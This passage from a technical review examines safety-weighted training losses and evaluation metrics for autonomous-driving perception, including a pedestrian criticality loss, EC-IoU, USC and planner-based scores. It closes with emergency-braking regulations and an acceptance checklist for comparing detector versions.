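The adapted loss adds only 1% to the loss for a critical pedestrian whom the detector has almost completely missed, while a class weight of 10 would multiply the loss by ten at every probability. In absolute terms, the increase is largest when the detector assigns the pedestrian a probability of about 0.25. The method should therefore mainly help with pedestrians whom the detector partly recognises, many of whom could also be detected by lowering the decision threshold. It does little for pedestrians whom the detector confidently misses, and no cost matrix can recover those either.

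### What it changed on nuScenes

The researchers tested the loss on RetinaNet and FCOS, two detectors that find objects in a single pass over the image. They first trained both on a related image collection, then fine-tuned them for about four epochs on front-camera images from nuScenes. They applied the new weight only to pedestrians.

A pedestrian counted as critical if the time to collision was below 1.7 seconds and the distance was below 20 metres. The time threshold was 1.7 seconds because a car at 30 mph may need that long to brake. Another 1,126 pedestrians were within 20 metres but had a longer time to collision. These counted as potentially critical, and the rest as non-critical.

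| Detector | Loss | Recall, critical | Recall, potentially critical | Recall, non-critical | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | Focal, γ = 2 | 88.1% | 79.0% | 44.1% | 78.2% |
| RetinaNet | Focal, γ = 1 | 89.9% | 77.5% | 41.1% | 83.0% |
| RetinaNet | Safety-adapted | 90.6% | 80.3% | 43.3% | 77.8% |
| FCOS | Focal, γ = 2 | 91.8% | 87.9% | 64.9% | 31.6% |
| FCOS | Focal, γ = 1 | 83.0% | 79.6% | 53.5% | 32.0% |
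| FCOS | Safety-adapted | 95.0% | 87.8% | 64.4% | 32.2% |

With the adapted loss, RetinaNet missed about 15 critical pedestrians instead of 19, and FCOS missed about 8 instead of 13. Precision hardly changed, so the gains didn't come simply from reporting many more boxes. But recall rose by only 2.5 and 3.2 percentage points, and with a sample of 159 critical pedestrians, a recall near 90% has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Some of the 159 may also be the same person in successive images. The paper reports no repeated runs, so the improvement could be partly chance, although both detectors improved.

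Lowering γ to 1 for every object was meant to test whether a general increase in the loss would work as well as the adapted loss. For critical pedestrians, it did slightly worse with RetinaNet and much worse with FCOS. However, it also raised the loss for background, which the adapted loss left unchanged. A fairer control would have given all pedestrians the same κ.

A further test suggests the reachable sets may not be necessary. With distance alone as the weight, both detectors found as many critical pedestrians as with the combined weight, but their precision fell from 77.8% to 72.1% for RetinaNet and from 32.2% to 29.1% for FCOS. With time to collision alone, RetinaNet's critical recall rose to 91.8%, but FCOS's fell to 92.5%. Lyssenko and colleagues conclude that distance can be a reasonable substitute, depending on the detector.

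The weight applies only to real pedestrians. A false alarm 8 metres ahead, which could trigger hard braking, is penalised no more in training than one 80 metres ahead. The researchers couldn't calculate precision separately for critical pedestrians, because a false detection in a camera image has no true position from which to compute a distance. They leave the danger of false detections to future work. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) offers a possible solution. It gives a criticality weight to detected objects as well as real ones, and uses the detector's own estimates of position and speed where there is no real object.

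### EC-IoU: pricing errors of position

A detector can also find a lorry and place it too far away, in which case the planner thinks the car has more room than it does. Ordinary IoU treats a box one metre too far away the same as a box one metre too close. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, proposed an "ego-centric" version that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car. The weight of a point on the object is

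$$w = \left(\frac{\text{distance to the object's centre}}{\text{distance to the point}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where both distances start from the car carrying the detector, and α sets how strongly nearness counts. For another car that is 4 metres long and centred 10 metres ahead, the near end is 8 metres away. With α = 2 its weight is (10/8)² = 1.56, and the far end, at 12 metres, has a weight of 0.69.

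EC-IoU replaces the overlap and the true object's area in the IoU formula with weighted areas. The part of the predicted box outside the object keeps its ordinary area, so the detector can't get a perfect score by drawing an enormous box. The training loss is 1 − EC-IoU, sometimes with another term added. The next table shows the scores for a box of the right size that is one metre out of place, ignoring the car's width.

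| True position | Box | IoU | EC-IoU, α = 2 | EC-IoU, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1 m too close | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 10 m | 1 m too far | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 80 m | 1 m too close | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 80 m | 1 m too far | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

EC-IoU makes the cost of position errors asymmetric, but the asymmetry almost disappears at a distance. The centre of every object has a weight of 1, so EC-IoU doesn't make one object more important than another. It also doesn't help with a pedestrian who has no box, and it makes little difference for pedestrians who have one, because they are small. With α = 2, the nearest point of someone 0.6 metres deep standing 8 metres away has a weight of only 1.08.

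The first results fit this. The researchers fine-tuned PGD, a camera-based detector, on KITTI, an older driving dataset. They measured average precision, which summarises precision across levels of recall, and counted a box as correct only if its EC-IoU was high enough. The figures come from the best of ten runs.

| Training | Cars | Pedestrians | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PGD | 14.48% | 5.59% | 7.23% |
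| Fine-tuned with IoU loss | 17.95% | 4.45% | 9.36% |
| Fine-tuned with EC-IoU loss | 18.45% | 5.26% | 10.07% |

Fine-tuning with ordinary IoU produced about 3.5 of the 4.0 points gained for cars. For pedestrians, the EC-IoU loss did better than the IoU loss but worse than no fine-tuning. Liao and colleagues suspect this is because pedestrians are small, rarer in KITTI than cars, and seldom close. They suggest combining EC-IoU with weights for whole objects, which the pedestrian loss provides.

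### The 2026 results and the collisions on recorded drives

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, repeated the fine-tuning on nuScenes with α = 2 and α = 4. They used PGD and a newer detector, PETR, and averaged three runs of each. With more weight on the near side, general detection scores improved slightly, and NDS-USC, a safety-oriented score from the same researchers, rose by 0.6 to 1.2 points.

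They then added the EC-IoU loss to SparseDrive, an end-to-end system that detects objects and plans the car's path in one network. They left all the other losses unchanged and averaged the results of ten training trials. The detection score in the table is the nuScenes Detection Score, which combines average precision with errors in position, size, direction and speed.

| Training of SparseDrive | Detection score | EC-IoU | Collision rate | Average distance from the human driver's path |
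|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 52.43 | 42.46% | 0.111% | 0.59 m |
| With EC-IoU, α = 2 | 51.68 | 43.15% | 0.086% | 0.60 m |
| With EC-IoU, α = 4 | 51.46 | 43.25% | 0.078% | 0.60 m |

The collision rate fell by 30% with α = 4, but general detection, tracking and path prediction all became slightly worse. A team that chose its detector by the general detection score would have rejected the version with the fewest collisions.

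These collisions are hypothetical, because the test uses recorded drives. In the procedure described in *SparseDrive* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the network plans a path for the next three seconds, and the software checks whether a box the size of the car would overlap any other road user's box along that path. This avoids a fault in older versions, which divided the road into coarse squares. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) reports that, with squares of 0.6 metres, the human drivers' own paths "collided" in 3.0% of the validation samples, although the car had hit nothing.

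However, the car never drives the planned path. Each new plan starts from where the human driver took the car, so a small mistake can't grow into a large one. Other road users move as they did in the recording, whatever the network plans. *WorkIng* (2026) points out that a recording can't show the trade-off between safety and progress because the car's progress is already fixed. If the new loss made the car brake needlessly and hold up traffic, the collision rate wouldn't show it. The distance between the planned path and the human's would partly reveal needless braking, and it rose by only a centimetre.

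There were also very few collisions. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) puts the validation set at 6,019 samples, of which 5,119 are usable for planning, so a fall from 0.111% to 0.078% is a difference of about two samples. Running ten trials reduces the effect of chance variation between training runs, but all ten use the same few samples, and the paper that describes the trials doesn't report how much their results varied.

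Sun and colleagues reported a collision rate of 0.08% for the smaller version of SparseDrive, which has almost the same detection score as the 2026 baseline. So the EC-IoU loss brought the retrained network back to about the rate the original had reached without it. Liao and colleagues also didn't test SparseDrive with an ordinary IoU loss. On KITTI, that loss accounted for most of the gain for cars, so the improvement here may come from adding any overlap loss rather than from weighting the near side.

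A system can have a low collision rate on recordings and still drive very poorly in dangerous situations. UniAD, an earlier end-to-end system, had a collision rate of 0.61% in the same kind of test. *LaWanle* (2026) cites simulated crash scenarios with stopped, oncoming and crossing vehicles in which UniAD collided in 89% of runs. Those scenarios are much harder than everyday traffic, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends recorded tests as fast and useful, and attributes their weakness to the test data, in which most cars drive straight on. *SparseWorld* (2026) has already given SparseDrive a stronger test, in a simulator where its plans move the car.

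The EC-IoU results are therefore a reason to run such a test, and weak evidence that the loss prevents crashes.

### Danger weights in prediction and planning

*Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) applies a similar weight later in the system, when training a network to predict where pedestrians will walk. The loss is the squared error, multiplied by a penalty factor whenever the error exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 metres and a factor of 3, for example, an error of 0.4 metres gives a loss of 0.16 and one of 0.6 metres gives 1.08. The weight depends on the size of the error, not its direction. Predicting that a pedestrian will stay on the kerb when she steps into the road therefore gives the same loss as the reverse error of equal size, although only the first hides a danger.

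*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a network that generates video of how a scene might continue. Its training loss gives extra weight to the image regions around other road users. Without this weight, background dominates the loss because it fills most of the image, and the network models nearby road users poorly. The weight depends on whether a region contains a road user, so it doesn't account for the difference in danger between a parked car and a child running into the road.

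*DriveSafer* (2026) applies the weights to the planned path. Its training loss has separate penalties for leaving the driveable area, coming too close to other road users and moving abruptly. These penalize the vehicle's actions directly, and its actions are more closely linked to harm than any label is. But the collision penalty uses the true positions of other road users during training. On the road, the planner has only the system's own estimates, and a penalty on the path can't protect a pedestrian whom the system hasn't detected.

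A team can also change the training data instead of the loss. *CriticalScenes* (2026) uses ordinary recordings to generate realistic scenes in which another road user is on a collision course, and trains the planner on manoeuvres that avoid the crash. Unlike a larger weight on existing scenes, new scenes add variety. This could matter where danger is as rare as in nuScenes, because a large weight on a handful of dangerous scenes teaches the network mostly about those few.

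### Engineered weights and costs stated by people

The weights in the pedestrian loss and EC-IoU come from distances and times, whereas the costs in the Wuppertal survey came from people's judgements.

| | Pedestrian loss | EC-IoU | Survey costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it distinguishes | Pedestrians in more or less danger | The near and far sides of one object | Pairs of classes and the direction of the error |
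| Who chose the numbers | Engineers | Engineers | 520 volunteers, on a scale set by researchers |
| Price of a false alarm | The same for all | None for a box with no real object | Set for each pair of classes |
| Effect of distance | Large | Large for big objects, small for pedestrians | None in the cost matrix |

The engineered weights distinguish pedestrians by how much danger they are in, which the survey's cost matrix can't do because it has one entry for all pedestrians mistaken for road. A pedestrian with a κ of 0.98 is in more danger than one with a κ of 0.32, but these values don't establish how many needless stops would be as bad as missing either pedestrian, which was the survey's question. A team still needs a cost ratio, from harm estimates or from the public, and could then adjust it for each object's danger.

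The engineered numbers also involve judgement, even though they look like physical measurements. Lyssenko and colleagues chose to count time twice as much as distance, and Liao and colleagues chose which values of α to try. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) is unusually explicit about this. It ranks driving images by risk with hand-set weights, such as 0.19 for night and 0.11 for glare, and states that they are not learned from data. Glare has a low weight partly because it was rare in the 1,000 images available, although its rarity does not show how dangerous it is. The same scheme gives extra weight to small and distant pedestrians because they are hard to detect, while the pedestrian loss gives them the least weight. Both choices are defensible, but they would have opposite effects on a detector.

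Neither the pedestrian loss nor EC-IoU accounts for how badly a collision would injure someone. *EPSM* (2025) estimates injury severity from records of pedestrian accidents, and *SAFERad* (2025) uses the energy the car would bring to a collision, which quadruples when the speed difference doubles. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures false alarms by how much speed the car loses, and misses by how hard it would have to brake. All three score perception, but a team could build training weights from the same quantities. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a dataset whose danger labels account for movement, and a method for predicting those labels.

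Objects with a low weight need to be evaluated separately. The pedestrian loss still applies the ordinary focal loss to them, so training doesn't ignore them, but they make up a smaller share of the total loss. RetinaNet's recall for non-critical pedestrians fell by 0.8 points. If that figure covers all of the more than 6,300 non-critical pedestrians, the detector missed about 50 more of them while finding four more critical ones. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the paper gives this recall as both 43.3% and 49.2% for the same detector and loss function.

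Missing a distant person is usually less serious, but it delays tracking, which leaves the car with less evidence of which way the person is walking. The delay matters more at higher speeds. On a dry road, a pedestrian 30 metres ahead of a car at 30 mph and one 80 metres ahead of a car at 60 mph are both just beyond the stopping distance. With the invented limits of 5 seconds and 50 metres, the first pedestrian has a weight of 0.75 and the second 0.43. A team that takes its limits from city traffic would give too little weight to the people its cars approach fastest, so it should recalculate the limits for the highest speed at which the detector will operate.

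## Testing whether the changed detector makes driving safer

A team that has changed its misclassification costs or its training must choose between the old and new versions of its detector. Teams usually make this choice by comparing benchmark scores, but a benchmark that counts all errors equally tends to give a lower score to a detector that raises more false alarms so that it misses fewer people.

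### Why an accuracy score can pick the wrong detector

Suppose a test contains 1,000 objects, of which 100 are people. Detector A misses 10 people and raises 10 false alarms, while detector B misses 2 people and raises 50 false alarms. A labels 98.0% of the objects correctly and B labels 94.8% correctly. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs r, A's errors cost 10r + 10 and B's cost 2r + 50.

| Cost ratio r | Total cost of A | Total cost of B | Better detector |
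|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 52 | A |
| 5 | 60 | 60 | Tie |
| 10 | 110 | 70 | B |
| 30 | 310 | 110 | B |
| 100 | 1,010 | 250 | B |

A ranks higher on accuracy because accuracy corresponds to the first row. In the Wuppertal survey, all four groups gave a ratio above 5 for confusing people with road, so all of them would prefer B. A team should report the total cost over a range of ratios and state where the ranking changes. Readers who disagree with the team's ratio can then see whether their own ratio would change the choice.

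The ratio at which the detectors tie also depends on the share of objects in the test that are people. If only 100 of 10,000 objects were people, the same error rates would give A 110 false alarms and B 550, and the detectors would tie at a ratio of 55 instead of 5. Test data with a larger share of people than the road has therefore make a sensitive detector look better than it would on the road.

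### Weighting each wrong pixel

One remedy is to keep a familiar score but count some errors more than others. Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues, in *What Does Really Count?*, give each wrongly labelled pixel i a weight w(i) and leave the correct pixels unweighted:

$$\text{weighted IoU} = \frac{\text{correct pixels}}{\text{correct pixels} + \sum_{\text{wrong pixels } i} w(i)}$$

When every weight is 1, this is ordinary IoU. Each weight combines five criteria: how many people are nearby, how uncertain the network is, how unusual the predicted class is at that position, how soon the car could reach the object, and the cost of the misclassification. That cost is based on injury severity and the money lost in the resulting accidents, and labelling a person as driveable ground is among the worst errors.

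To test the score, the researchers relabelled part of a person as road in one Cityscapes image. The image's mean IoU was then 60.67%, close to the 61.47% of an average image, while its weighted mean IoU was 56.03%. They don't give the weighted score before the change, so the relabelling may account for only part of the gap between the two scores. An image they hadn't altered had a gap of more than six points.

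Combining the criteria also reduces the effect of the confusion cost. If all five count equally and the other four are neutral, a confusion counts at most 1.6 times as much as an ordinary error. Two of the criteria depend on the network's output, so the same mistake can get different weights in two networks. Being confidently wrong about a person gets a lower weight than being wrong but unsure. Breitenstein and colleagues designed the score to find difficult images, and it suits that purpose better than choosing between detectors.

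### Comparing the car's plans

A more direct approach is to run a planner twice, once with the detected objects and once with the true ones, and measure how much its plans differ. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced a measure of this kind, planning KL-divergence (PKL). The planner outputs a probability for each place the car might be at each moment of the next few seconds. PKL adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

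$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \text{true objects}) \,\|\, p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \text{detected objects})\big)$$

Here x is the car's position, Δ is the time ahead, and D_KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. PKL is zero if the detector's errors leave the plan unchanged.

A follow-up analysis, *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), found that PKL and mean average precision (mAP) agree overall but differ at intersections, at high speed, in dense traffic, in rain, at night and when the car is standing still. For one detector, PKL was 0.13 when the car was standing still and 0.77 over all scenes, while mAP was similar, at 0.49 and 0.53. The detector made about as many errors as usual, but they hardly affected a car that wasn't moving.

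However, the size of a change in the car's plan doesn't measure the harm it does. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) describes a car that makes a long detour around a cone that isn't there, and another that swerves slightly and hits a real cone. The second car's plan changes less but does more damage. If a car can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, an error may also send it the other way, which changes the plan a great deal without doing any harm.

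Li and Yang instead ask how an error changes the planner's comparison of its options. In their example, a car 2 metres wide drives along a road 6 metres wide. The planner assigns a cost of 10 to hitting a cone and 5 to braking hard. The cone is near the left edge, so the car should drive on. If perception places the cone 2 metres too far to the right, in the car's path, the car brakes unnecessarily. By the same reasoning, a larger error of 5 metres to the right would do no harm, because it would place the cone near the opposite edge.

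Their method splits each error into a part that changes the planner's comparison of actions and a part that doesn't, and scores only the first. The score therefore accounts for the harm of each action, but it requires a planner that assigns explicit values to outcomes, and it will be wrong if those values are wrong.

### USC: is the box large enough and near enough?

Other scores can be computed without a planner. *USC* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), short for "uncompromising spatial constraints", sets two requirements for a predicted box, based on what a car needs to avoid hitting an object it has detected. Seen from the car, the box must cover the whole object, and seen from above, the box's sides facing the car must be no farther away than the object's real sides.

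The score multiplies a measure of each. The first is the share of the object's area in the camera view that the predicted box covers. The second compares the true and predicted distances d at the object's nearest point and at its visible left and right corners:

$$\text{distance score} = \left( \prod_{\text{3 points}} \frac{d_{\text{true}}}{\max(d_{\text{predicted}},\, d_{\text{true}})} \right)^{1/3}$$

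Suppose an object's flat front is 10 metres ahead, and the detector places a box of the right size one metre too far away. From the car, the box looks smaller than the object and covers about 83% of it. The distance score is 10/11, or 0.91, so USC is about 0.75. If the box is one metre too close, USC is 1, although the ordinary overlap is the same in both cases. A team that implements the score should use this version of the formula, because the one in the researchers' 2026 paper can exceed 1 when boxes are too close.

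A detector can easily score well on USC alone by drawing enormous boxes, which would make the car brake for objects beside its path. USC also applies only to objects the detector has found. Liao and colleagues therefore average it with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which accounts for misses and false alarms. mAP has a weight of one quarter in the combined score, NDS-USC.

### How well the scores predict collisions

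Liao and colleagues tested the scores in a simulated car park. A pedestrian crossed the driveway, and the car braked fully if it detected an object within its braking range. They ran 100 simulations with each of 12 detectors and calculated how closely each score correlated with the collision rate. A correlation of 1 would mean that the collision rate fell in exact proportion as the score rose.

*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger simulation, which gave quite different results for mAP. The simulation tested 16 lidar detectors in a complete driving system, each on 36 city routes of about 1.5 km.

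| Score | Correlation, 12 detectors in the car park | Correlation, 16 detectors on city routes |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 | 0.903 |
| NDS | 0.806 | 0.907 |
| USC, averaged over classes | 0.814 | – |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 | – |
| mAP with more weight on near objects | – | 0.955 |
| Average difference between the car's plans | – | 0.770 |

Ordinary mAP predicted collisions well on the city routes, probably because the detectors there differed so much. Schreier and colleagues used eight designs, each tested after 36 and after 72 hours of training. In the car park, ten of the 12 detectors were fine-tuned versions of the same one, PGD. A team that changes only the misclassification costs is also comparing similar detectors, so mAP will probably predict collisions less well for them than it did on the city routes.

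With only 12 detectors, the correlations are imprecise. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.91 for mAP and from 0.75 to 0.98 for NDS-USC. These intervals are too narrow, because the calculation treats the detectors as unrelated. The car park test also didn't penalise false alarms, so a car that repeatedly braked for shadows would have had no collisions.

The city routes did reveal this problem. Giving near objects more weight made collisions easier to predict but made the overall driving score, which also depends on how much of the route the car completes, harder to predict. Schreier and colleagues explain that this weighting favours defensive cars, which complete less of their routes. The comparison of plans was worse than mAP at predicting both collisions and the driving score, and Schreier and colleagues advise against relying on that comparison alone.

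In 2026, Liao and colleagues applied their scores to nine detectors that use cameras, lidar or both. Some detectors with strong conventional scores, including PGD and BEVFusion, did worse on USC. Camera detectors scored closer to lidar detectors than usual, because USC doesn't penalise boxes that are too large or too near. The choice of score therefore affects which detector looks best, but the comparison included no new collision test, so it can't show which ranking is right.

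The same paper uses the correlation to estimate how many crashes better perception would prevent. It assumes 5.48 collisions a year at an intersection with some automated cars, and calculates that roadside sensors would reduce this to 2.67. The calculation attributes most of the random variation in yearly collision counts to differences in perception, but the counts would vary by chance even if perception never changed. Liao and colleagues say the estimate relies on strong assumptions, and a team shouldn't use this method to convert its own score into lives saved.

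### What happens to a label after the detector

A changed label has to pass through tracking, sensor fusion and planning before it can affect the brakes. The driving system on the city routes ignored detections with a confidence below 0.3 and passed an object to the planner only after tracking it for four frames in a row. Because of the 0.3 limit, raising the cost ratio above about 2.3 would have no further effect.

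Requiring a detection in four consecutive frames removes many brief false alarms. If each frame has a 30% chance of showing a phantom pedestrian, and errors are independent between frames, all four frames show one only 0.8% of the time. The requirement also widens differences in recall. Under the same assumption, a detector with 80% recall per frame finds a person in all four frames 41% of the time, while one with 90% recall does so 66% of the time. Real errors tend to persist from frame to frame, so both effects are usually smaller. A tracker can also cause harm, as in the Tempe crash.

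Fusion with a second sensor can even reverse the choice between detectors. Suppose the car reacts only if a second sensor confirms the detection, and that sensor confirms 90% of real people and 10% of false alarms. If its errors are independent of the detector's, the results for A and B become:

| Detector | People missed | False alarms | Errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, confirmed | 19 | 1 | 20 |
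| B, confirmed | 11.8 | 5 | 16.8 |

B is now better even if all errors are weighted equally. But the car misses more people than it would with either detector alone, so a team that adds such a confirmation step also has to reconsider the cost ratio.

Fusion can also shift the predicted boxes. Liao and colleagues compared lidar on the car alone with lidar on the car and at the roadside, using recordings from an intersection in Garching, Germany. In the example they show, adding the roadside data removed several false alarms but placed the vehicle ahead slightly too far away. The combined system's average precision was 10.5 points higher when measured by ordinary overlap (67.5% against 57.0%), but only 0.7 points higher when measured by EC-IoU, which penalizes boxes that are too far away more heavily.

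### Letting the planner weigh the harm

If later modules can undo a label, perception could instead pass its class probabilities to the planner, which would weigh the harm of each action. This has a clear advantage in theory, because a planner has more options than there are labels. The table uses invented harms for three actions. The harm is 100 for keeping speed if a person is there, 10 for slowing gently if a person is there and 0.5 if not, and 5 for braking hard if nobody is there.

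| Probability of a person | Keep speed | Slow gently | Brake hard | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.51 | 5.00 | Keep speed |
| 5% | 5.00 | 0.98 | 4.75 | Slow gently |
| 50% | 50.00 | 5.25 | 2.50 | Brake hard |

If the detector gave only a label, the car would keep its speed for "road" and brake hard for "human". When the probability of a human is 5%, either response causes about five times as much expected harm as slowing gently.

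*Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a learned planner doesn't automatically make good use of information about uncertainty in its perception. In a simulator, an agent had to drive 150 metres along a straight road behind two cars that braked periodically. It saw the road as a simple overhead map labelled by class, and the researchers sometimes removed other cars from the map. They trained one agent without telling it about these errors, and another with a code indicating which cars were missing at that moment.

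| Agent, with changing errors | Runs completed | Share of actions that were braking | Average distance to the car in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 58% | 70% | 38 m |
| Informed | 33% | 57% | 29 m |

The informed agent drove less defensively and completed 25 percentage points fewer runs. Grabowsky and colleagues emphasise that it adapted to the situation, for example by closing the gap when the code indicated correct perception. Its runs were shorter on average, but that isn't necessarily an improvement, because a collision ends a run early.

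The reward may explain part of the result. The agent lost 50 points for a collision and 50 for running out of time, and it earned points for driving fast early in the run, so it had little incentive to accept a slower run to avoid a crash. Designing the planner's reward therefore also involves setting costs.

The experiment didn't directly test passing class probabilities to the planner. The code was always correct and identified the exact error, whereas a real network might report only a 10% chance of a person, and even that probability might be wrong. The researchers also tested one selected policy for each kind of agent, so another training run might have given a different result. Passing probabilities still makes sense in theory, but the planner needs accurate probabilities and suitable costs, and the team has to test the new system on the road or in simulation like any other version.

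### What remains of label costs in end-to-end systems

An end-to-end system may detect objects but plan from the network's internal features instead of the labels. In that case, a cost matrix applied to the detection output changes the displayed boxes but not the car's path. Costs can still influence training through the detection task, as in the EC-IoU experiment with SparseDrive.

The loss on the path can also reintroduce the assumption of equal costs. Many systems learn to copy a human driver's path, with error measured as the distance from it. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) point out in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* that moving into the left or right lane of a motorway can give the same error, even if one lane is empty and the other contains a car. The highest-probability rule for choosing labels likewise ignores differences in cost between errors.

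Such measures are also poor predictors of how well a car drives. Aich and colleagues compared errors on recorded data with driving results in a simulator, and found an even weaker relation between the two than earlier studies had reported.

They then gave more weight to errors in scenes where the network was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and calculating how much its outputs varied. The weighting improved the correlation with driving results by over 13% in simulation, and by more in tests with a small remote-controlled car. The method needs no labelled objects, which makes it practical for end-to-end systems. But like the uncertainty criterion in the weighted IoU, it adds little weight to errors the network makes confidently.

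These systems therefore need tests in which their own decisions move the car. *NeuroNCAP* runs such tests with simulated sensor data, in scenarios where a crash is likely unless the car reacts quickly.

### False-activation tests in emergency-braking rules

Rules for emergency braking require tests of the whole car, including some for needless braking. The US standard FMVSS 127, which NHTSA adopted in 2024, has two such tests. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind used to cover road trenches in one test, and between two parked cars in the other. The system must not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more of braking. A car that lost 10 mph over three seconds, as some Tesla drivers described, would stay below that limit.

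UN Regulation 152, which the EU uses to approve emergency braking in cars and vans, requires manufacturers to show that the system avoids braking when no collision is imminent. Its scenarios include a car ahead that turns off the road and a stationary object beyond a bend.

FMVSS 127, as adopted, applies to most new light vehicles from September 2029. A carmakers' association challenged it in court in January 2025, so a team should check the current text and deadline. Such tests cover only a few known causes of false alarms, so a car that brakes for no reason once every 1,000 km would probably pass both US tests.

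### An acceptance checklist

The team should set its limits before running the tests so that it can't adjust them to favor the version it prefers. It should compare the old and new versions of the detector on the same recordings and scenarios, with the rest of the driving system unchanged.

1. **Misses by distance.** For each speed and road surface, count the people whom the car has not detected by the time it reaches its stopping distance. Count people instead of pixels, and report fog and low sun separately. Vassilev and colleagues found that poor light from these conditions affected detectors most, although they tested only stop signs.
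2. **False alarms per kilometre.** Count those that remain after tracking and fusion, and record how hard each would make the car brake. If the car makes no needless hard stop in 1,000 km, the true rate could still be as high as about three per 1,000 km, at 95% confidence.
3. **Closed-loop collisions.** Let the car drive in simulation, in ordinary traffic as well as in dangerous scenarios, and record needless stops and unfinished routes along with collisions. Detecting a fall in the collision rate from 10% to 5% takes about 430 independent runs of each version.
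4. **Stability under small changes of cost.** Halve and double each important cost in turn, then repeat the first two counts. If the better version changes within the range of costs that the team considers defensible, as A and B do between ratios of 3 and 10, the team must narrow that range or find a detector that does well across it.
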